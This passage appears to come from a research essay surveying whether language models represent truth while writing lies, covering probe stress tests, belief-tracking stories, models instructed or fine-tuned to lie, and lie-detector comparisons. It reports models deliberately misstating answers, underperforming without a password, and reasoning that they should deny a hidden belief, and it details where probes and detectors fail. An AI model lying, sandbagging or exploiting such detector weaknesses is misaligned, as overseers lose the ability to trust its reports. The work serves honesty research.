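Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. The methods included CCS, principal component analysis, direct prompting, and probes trained on labelled easy facts in the hope that they would work on harder ones. Most tests used the base model Llama 3.1 8B.

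In one task, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt added that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when the tense changed. We would expect the larger drop from the character's agreement if the model represents opinions prominently.

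The task closest to the persuasive text in this debate used claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each claim had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked which claims were correct, every method except ensembles that combined many principal components made predictions that matched the political labels better than the factual ones.

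One of the methods that failed was a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. Such probes had transferred almost perfectly to Spanish vocabulary in larger models, but on political claims this one followed the speaker's party. The 8-billion-parameter model may not have known many of PolitiFact's verdicts, so the result doesn't show that the probe missed a truth the model represented. The result is still discouraging for using the probe on propaganda, because it would confidently sort the claims by party.

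Canavan and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on a mix of mathematics solutions and political value judgements, which have no factual answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. For every method, the mathematics accounted for less than 60 per cent of the variation in scores, where 50 per cent would mean equal confidence about both. According to the team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), one prompting method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

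Burns proposed identifying a model's own view by its confidence on questions where people are unsure. Current methods can be just as confident about questions that have no correct answer, which weakens the proposal.

The researchers also tried combining several probes, and mixing training on easy labelled facts with training without labels. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably. The cluster method from 2024 didn't change their conclusions.

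### Stories in which a character is mistaken

The Alice experiments and the stress tests examine whether a method can pick out truth from everything a model represents. Other work tests whether a model represents the state of a situation separately from what someone in it believes. It is based on a test from child psychology in which a character misses a change, such as someone moving an object, and the child must say what the character now thinks.

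*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) includes a story about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers followed the story with a sentence such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained two kinds of probe on the model's attention heads, one to predict whether the sentence was true in the story and the other to predict whether it was true according to Noor.

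Noor's belief is hard for a linear probe to read. If she saw the swap, she believes "almond milk" is true and "oat milk" is false, and if she didn't, she believes the reverse. The answer depends on whether the milk named in the statement matches what she saw, just as it depended on whether the seller's claim matched the garage invoice. A linear probe takes a weighted sum, which can't detect a match between two things unless the model has already combined them.

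In the openly available model Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes could read the state of the milk from many attention heads. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on a group in the middle layers. Some heads encoded both, so a probe could read whether Noor and an all-knowing reader agreed.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads while the model answered questions about characters' beliefs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

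| Direction added to Mistral-7B | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "true in the story" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "true for the character, false in the story" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered with the real state of the milk, even when the character had missed the change. Steering with the direction that contrasts the character's belief with the facts doubled Mistral's accuracy on those stories. It also helped, though less, on two tasks the researchers hadn't derived the direction for, including predicting what the character would do next.

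The results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, are weaker than they look. The same kind of steering raised the model's accuracy from 47 to 74 per cent when the character had missed the change, but lowered it from 73 to 63 per cent when the character had seen it. The share of stories on which the model got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. Steering may just have made DeepSeek more inclined to answer that characters are mistaken.

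*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, works out what a character believes. In the stories, two people in a restaurant each fill a container with a different drink. For example, Bob fills one with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds.

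As it processes the text, the model gives each person, container and drink a marker for its order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the markers for "second person" and "second container" alongside the one for "second drink". To answer the question, it uses the person and container to look back for the matching drink marker, then uses that marker to retrieve the drink.

The evidence for this comes from a patching experiment. The researchers took a second story with new drinks, in which the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activation at the last token of that prompt into the run on the Bob and Carla story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers the activation must have held something like "the first drink"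 rather than the name of a drink, so the model retrieved the first drink in the Bob and Carla story.

If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates another marker to record this and uses it to look up what Carla did. Changing that marker from "cannot observe" to "can observe" changed the model's answer about what Bob believes from "unknown" to Carla's drink.

In these stories, Llama seems to store each event once and determine who has access to it when that matters, rather than store a separate world for each character. This resembles one shared picture of the world with corrections for each author. Characters in the basic stories can lack information but never hold false beliefs. However, Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in the collection that Noor's story comes from.

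Models separate facts from a speaker's beliefs less reliably than people do. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 openly available models, reports that earlier studies commonly found that models respond to what characters believe but fall short of humans and fail after small changes to the story. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model that correctly describes someone's mental state doesn't always act consistently with that description.

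These experiments count against the version of the objection in which a model only averages opinions, because Noor's belief differs from what is in the pitcher and the model represents both. They don't refute the stronger version, because a model that represented only Noor's belief and the narrator's belief would produce the same results. The narrator tells the reader that the coworker swapped the milk, so the "facts" of the story are whatever the narrator asserts. A dishonest car advertisement has no narrator to describe the state of the gearbox, so a model can only infer it from other text.

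### Statements that informed people get wrong

Researchers can distinguish the fact-tracking predictor from the belief-only one only with statements on which the facts and informed opinion differ. Most tests of truth directions use statements like the one in the top row of this table.

| Statement | Facts | Informed opinion | Popular opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | true | true |
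| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | false | often true |
| This year's gearbox castings are sound (in the example where every mechanic is wrong) | false | true | true |

Researchers would have to score statements like the one in the bottom row separately, rather than add a few to an ordinary test. If informed people are wrong about 10 of 1,000 statements, a probe that perfectly tracks their opinion scores 99 per cent. The best real probes make more errors than that for other reasons, so researchers could not use the overall score to tell whether a probe tracks the truth or informed opinion.

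TruthfulQA's common misconceptions are like the statement in the middle row. When Farquhar and colleagues applied methods that don't use labels to Chinchilla's TruthfulQA answers, accuracy was poor and the true and false answers didn't form visible clusters. Both improved after they added an instruction to interpret questions literally, whether or not the prompt also described a professor who avoids common myths. Other models didn't show this pattern as consistently. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a detector of what a model knows shouldn't depend on how the prompt is worded. The improvement suggests that the prompt affects whose opinion is prominent in the activations. But even a method with a perfect score on TruthfulQA would only separate informed opinion from popular opinion, because the answer key consists of what informed people think.

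The claims that Slocum and colleagues planted in Llama 3.3 through training come closer to the bottom row. Probes classified most of them as true, in line with the new training documents, which is the result expected from a belief-only predictor. But a fact-tracking predictor might have given the same result, because the model had seen little text that contradicted the more plausible claims.

A fair test needs text in which everyone states one thing and the evidence points to another. Researchers could generate such text about 400 invented car models. Reviewers and mechanics would describe every gearbox as durable. Half the models, chosen at random, would have bad gearbox castings, and 3 per cent of their owners' advertisements would mention slipping gears, compared with 1 per cent for the other half. No document would connect the slipping to the castings. The researchers would train a network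 on this text, fit a truth probe to statements about other parts of the cars, where the reviews and the evidence agree, and then apply the probe to the claim that each gearbox is durable.

A probe that tracks informed opinion would classify the claim as true for all 400 car models, while one that tracks the facts would classify it as false for about 200 of them. The network might also represent the reviewers' opinion along one direction and an estimate of the real fault along another, so a single probe could miss the second. Steering could help test for this if the training text also included breakdown reports. Shifting the estimate of the fault should then change how many breakdowns the network predicts for a car without changing the praise it predicts from reviewers.

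## What happens inside a model while it writes a lie

Training a new network on invented cars would let researchers decide what every author knows, but testing existing models is quicker. Researchers can tell a chat assistant to lie about the capital of Australia, or train a model to answer wrongly in certain situations, and then inspect its activations while it writes the false answer. To lie convincingly, the model has to predict what a liar would write, so these experiments can test whether it works out the truth in the process.

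Most of this research counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Researchers can't observe a belief, so they usually ask the same question when the model has no reason to lie and treat a consistent answer as what it believes. Under this definition, even a reply that would fool nobody can count as a lie. A 2026 blog post by the research group EleutherAI describes a benchmark reply in which a model explains that Ankara is in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer and then writes that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

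### What a trace of the truth would mean

Suppose a model writes that Melbourne is the capital of Australia while its middle layers represent the correct answer, Canberra. We would expect this if predicting a liar's text requires representing the truth.

But the model might not use this trace, since probes can find information that a model doesn't use. For the company that inflates its sales by 20 per cent, a model might compute the true figure first and use it to predict the reported one. If so, changing the internal figure from 500 to 450 should lower the prediction from 600 to 540.

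Even finding a trace of the truth that the lie depends on would not settle the main dispute, because in these experiments the liar knows whatever the model knows. A trace of "Canberra" could be the model's estimate of the facts or its estimate of what the liar believes, and the experiments don't distinguish the two.

### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose wrong answers followed known rules. They started with eight language models, six of them Pythia base models, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and followed a rule that produced systematic errors when Bob appeared.

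The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap between them:

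(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76.

When the probes didn't also have to cope with harder questions, the best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap.

The truth was easiest to recover from the middle layers. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes predicted Bob's wrong answers, which the model was outputting, instead of the correct ones. But almost all the information about the truth was still present in Bob's prompts. A probe trained on correct answers from those prompts scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

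Bob's rules differ in whether they need the truth, which makes it possible to check whether that matters.

| Task | What Bob's answer depends on | Does it need the right answer? | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | whether the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one | yes | 81% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never" | no | 86% |
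| Is this review positive? | whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words | no | 92% |

For the sum 27 + 35, Bob accepts 72 and rejects 62, so the natural way to predict his answers is to add the numbers correctly first. A word list is enough to predict his answers about reviews. Yet probes recovered the right answer about reviews at least as well as the right answer about sums.

So a model can represent the correct answer while writing a false one, even when it doesn't need the correct answer to produce the false one. These models probably did so because each also had to answer the same kind of question correctly for Alice. In the addition task, her name or Bob's came only after the sum, so the network had to be ready to answer for either. The experiment is good evidence that a network can keep the right answer while predicting an unreliable speaker, but poor evidence that predicting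 that speaker causes it to do so.

### Models told to lie

Telling a model to lie is easier than fine-tuning it to lie. The forum series *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* tested 15 chat models on true and false scientific statements that the models could already judge correctly. It told them to answer either honestly or "in a lying manner" and tracked their activations layer by layer.

In Llama-2-7b-chat, the activations for prompts that called for honesty and prompts that called for lying separated at about layer 8 or 9. The activations for true and false statements separated at about layer 13 or 14 under both instructions. Up to that point, the direction from true to false was much the same whether or not the model was about to lie. Over the next few layers, the direction under the instruction to lie turned, and by about layer 19 it pointed the opposite way.

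A probe that learned the honest direction at layer 14 should therefore still work when the model lies, while one from layer 19 should be wrong about nearly every lie. This fits the pattern in the quirky models, where the middle layers represented the truth and later layers followed the output. The series interprets the reversal between layers as the model working out the right answer and then inverting it. A small model, Qwen-1.8b-chat, separated true from false but didn't show this reversal. It also didn't lie when told to, although the series tried only one way of asking it to.

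The turn shows that something changes before the model answers, but the late layers might represent only whether the model is about to write "true" or "false", and not the truth itself. The same doubt applies to *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025). Its probes predicted the final answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct from their middle layers, whatever the instruction, and it infers that the models preserve the factual signal. But when a model lies in reply to a true-or-false question, its answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the answer could be detecting a decision the model has already made about what to write.

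In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model to lie on true-or-false questions. They both probed the model and intervened on it, and found five layers that seemed especially important for lying. Changing the activations of 46 attention heads in those layers made the model answer honestly.

The steps are easier to see when a question has more than two possible answers. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to deceive the user in one word about the capital of Australia. They used the logit lens, which converts the activation at an intermediate layer into a guess at the next word. At the question mark, the late layers' guess was "Canberra", with high confidence. At the formatting markers that follow and open the assistant's turn, the guesses varied between "New York", "Sydney" and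 "Perth". The final prediction was "Melbourne".

This is about as clear as a passing trace gets, but it is a single example. Huan and colleagues also found that the model rehearses answers this way when it is telling the truth. "Canberra" may have appeared at the question mark only because an assistant starts answering any question as soon as the question ends.

Their broader interventions switched off components at the formatting markers, with results averaged over 200 prompts. Doing this in the early and middle layers often made the model tell the truth again. Information about the subject of the question reached those markers at around layer 10, and information about the words that called for a lie reached them at around layers 11 and 12. Switching off just 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the rate of its ordinary mistakes.

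Some of the 12 heads may carry the instruction to lie rather than suppress a truth the model has already computed. Without that instruction, the model would have an ordinary question to answer, so its correct answer would be weak evidence of what it had computed while lying.

### Lies nobody asked for

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of detecting lies and of making models more honest in five settings. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when the user seemed to want the information for something harmful, but answered correctly when asked the same question neutrally. In three of the five settings, the researchers had fine-tuned the model to lie or hide something.

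In the harmful-question setting, the researchers' best detector for a related model, Claude Haiku 3.5, classified every case correctly using a single internal feature that seemed to represent "correct multiple-choice answer". The activations marked the right option when the model tended to choose the wrong one without being told to lie. However, the researchers had forced the model to begin its response with an opening bracket, because otherwise it often refused to answer. Multiple-choice prompts also include the right answer, so the model only had to recognise it.

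Wang and colleagues stopped working on general truth probes after poor results in two settings. Asking a model whether a quoted transcript contained falsehoods worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.82 across the five settings. Further training on honest replies raised this to 0.88. Such training also increased the share of honest responses from 27 to 52 per cent, and to 65 per cent with a suitable prompt. Because the training was unrelated to the test questions, the models must already have had much of the information they had been misstating.

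That evidence doesn't show what the models were computing while they wrote the lie. For example, Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve mathematics problems like a stronger model when the prompt contained a password, and like the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 when it didn't. Without the password, the model was predicting a less able author's mistakes. When the researchers quoted its solutions back to it, still without the password, it distinguished false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.87. But it could have produced a bad solution by skipping a step, and worked out the right one only when asked to check.

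The researchers also had the model continue the conversation in the user's voice. The imaginary user objected to 77 per cent of the wrong solutions, but also to 40 per cent of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues say that the model may believe its wrong answers, or that "belief" may be the wrong idea for a model whose answers depend so much on context.

### What the detectors detect

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection, contains lies that models told on instruction and lies that they were fine-tuned to tell. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the two leading kinds of lie detector scored close to chance in many of the collection's settings. The paper suggests that the problem lay partly in the models. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may come to believe the claim or produce it automatically, and a detector that finds no lie would then be right. Cooney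 and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that those models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

They built 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and kept only examples where the reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. One model was trained to believe that its user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it used feminine endings. When asked whether it knew the user's gender, it reasoned that it did know and should deny it, and then denied it. On tasks that the training had not covered, the models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the base model. No conversation contained the user's real gender, so a detector here could at best find a belief that wasn't based on any fact.

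Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on these models and on prompted lies about trivia. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies labeled honest.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Lies from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts under honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
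| Classifier of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detector in the bottom row looks for a pattern in the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions, which are asked after the model has made its statement and have nothing to do with the subject. Those answers can hardly contain the hidden fact, yet the detector did as well on prompted lies as a probe of the activations. It must be detecting something more general, such as an instruction to deceive or the character the model is playing. The probe in the top row may do the same, because the two halves of its training data have different instructions. High scores on prompted lies are therefore weak evidence that a model represents the truth it hides.

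Part of the fall in the right-hand column comes from where the researchers set the threshold. The first two detectors still ranked lies above honest replies with an AUROC of 0.75, so they could partly tell the two apart. The choice of threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. An earlier study reported that a probe like the one in the top row caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies while flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold, and correcting it lowered the share caught to 73.2 per cent.

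Another language model that read the written reasoning did best on the fine-tuned lies, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie. In a comparison of 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors did better on prompted lies from more capable models. Nobody has shown the same for lies that come from training.

Detectors also do worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues gathered about 200,000 examples of lying and honest replies from open models in 12 settings, then trained models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Detectors carried over to new lies that were similar in surface form. One trained on models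 denying one ability worked well on models hiding their skill at chess, while one trained on factual lies failed on role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations, and two of them bear on what a model must represent to predict a liar's words. A model told to speak for a drug company about a recall may take on the spokesman's beliefs while it plays the part, in which case there is no second, truer belief to find. In other cases, the model may not have access to the reason for its answer. When a star beside a wrong option led a model to choose it, the model justified its choice by the content of the question and didn't mention the star. The researchers had labelled this a lie, but the model may just have been making up a plausible reason. Their third explanation is that some lies are reflexes. Lies are difficult to label in general, and about a quarter of the researchers' labels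 changed when another model reviewed them.

### The judge that knows the answer

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest to build the best lie detector for three families of open models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some methods could use the suspect model's activations, while others could only read its text and question it, with help from a smaller judge model. The table shows average AUROC on the two validation sets, from results published by EleutherAI, one of the contestants.

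| Method | First set (Iris) | Second set (Notus) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge model reading the transcript | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' basic activation probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, without activations | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with activations | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A team from Groningen overtook EleutherAI on the last day, averaging about 0.97 with access to the model's internals and 0.95 without. The organisers kept a hidden test set for the final ranking.

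EleutherAI attributes such scores to fact-checking, so they don't prove that lying models leave a strong trace. Its method first hides the suspect's reply and has the judge answer the question itself. The judge then checks the suspect's claims against what it learned in training. This works because both models were trained on much the same text.

EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that the model Gemma 3 27B always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, in which the model apologised and said it didn't know. The reply was therefore false for the 60 questions Gemma could answer. Judges still separated the false replies from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, and whether the judge could answer the question itself predicted whether the reply was false with an AUROC of 0.82. This is an example of a predictor using its own knowledge of the facts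 to estimate what another model believes, but the predictor here was the judge, so the test provides no evidence about Gemma's activations.

The probes were much less reliable than the judge. EleutherAI ran five probes across its wider collection of deception datasets, and each did well on some datasets and worse than chance on others. In several cases a probe gave lies lower deception scores than honest replies, like the probe for false compliments that scored cold replies as dishonest.

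### Lies that need no truth

Huan and colleagues told a model to lie about Jeff Bezos, and it wrote that he was a line cook from New Orleans known for his jambalaya. One of the competition's models wrote that Somalia is a delicious type of pasta. To write either lie, a model needs to represent little more than the fact that almost anything it makes up will be false. A model that had not learned Australia's capital and picked at random from the eight state and territory capitals would still give a false answer seven times in eight.

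Most of the layer-by-layer studies used true-or-false questions, where knowing the truth gives the predictor a full bit of information, and they found that models represent the truth. Mallen and colleagues' results suggest that models can do so even when the truth doesn't help them predict the text. But their models were also trained to answer as Alice, a character who answers correctly, so the truth was still useful on other prompts.

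### Base models and human liars

The claim about deceptive text concerns what base models learn from human authors, but these experiments mostly tested other kinds of models. The layer-by-layer studies used assistants, whose training rewards correct answers, and the detector studies mostly used assistants or models given further training to deceive. An assistant's habit of answering questions could explain why "Canberra" appears before "Melbourne", even if predicting propaganda in the original training text contributed nothing.

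A direct test would give a base model the opening of a deceptive text written by a human, have the model continue it, and look for the hidden fact in the model's activations. None of these studies ran this test. Farquhar and colleagues came close with Chinchilla, but their Alice was an invented character whose errors followed a rule given by examples. The philosophybear experiment used real human liars and a base model, but the model only read their statements.

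Researchers could use court records from used-car fraud cases. They would place the garage invoice before the seller's advertisement and cut the text off just before the sentence about the gearbox. They would then train a probe on honest advertisements to detect the fault, and apply it to each layer at the cutoff. In half the cases, the text would make clear that the seller never saw the invoice. If the probe detects the fault only when the seller knew about it, the model is tracking what the seller knows. If the probe detects it either way, the model represents the fact separately from the seller's belief, though the researchers would still need to check that the lie depends on it. To do so, they could replace the gearbox fault in the activations with a worn clutch. If the model uses the fact, its advertisement should then avoid mentioning the clutch and praise the gearbox no more than an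 honest seller would.
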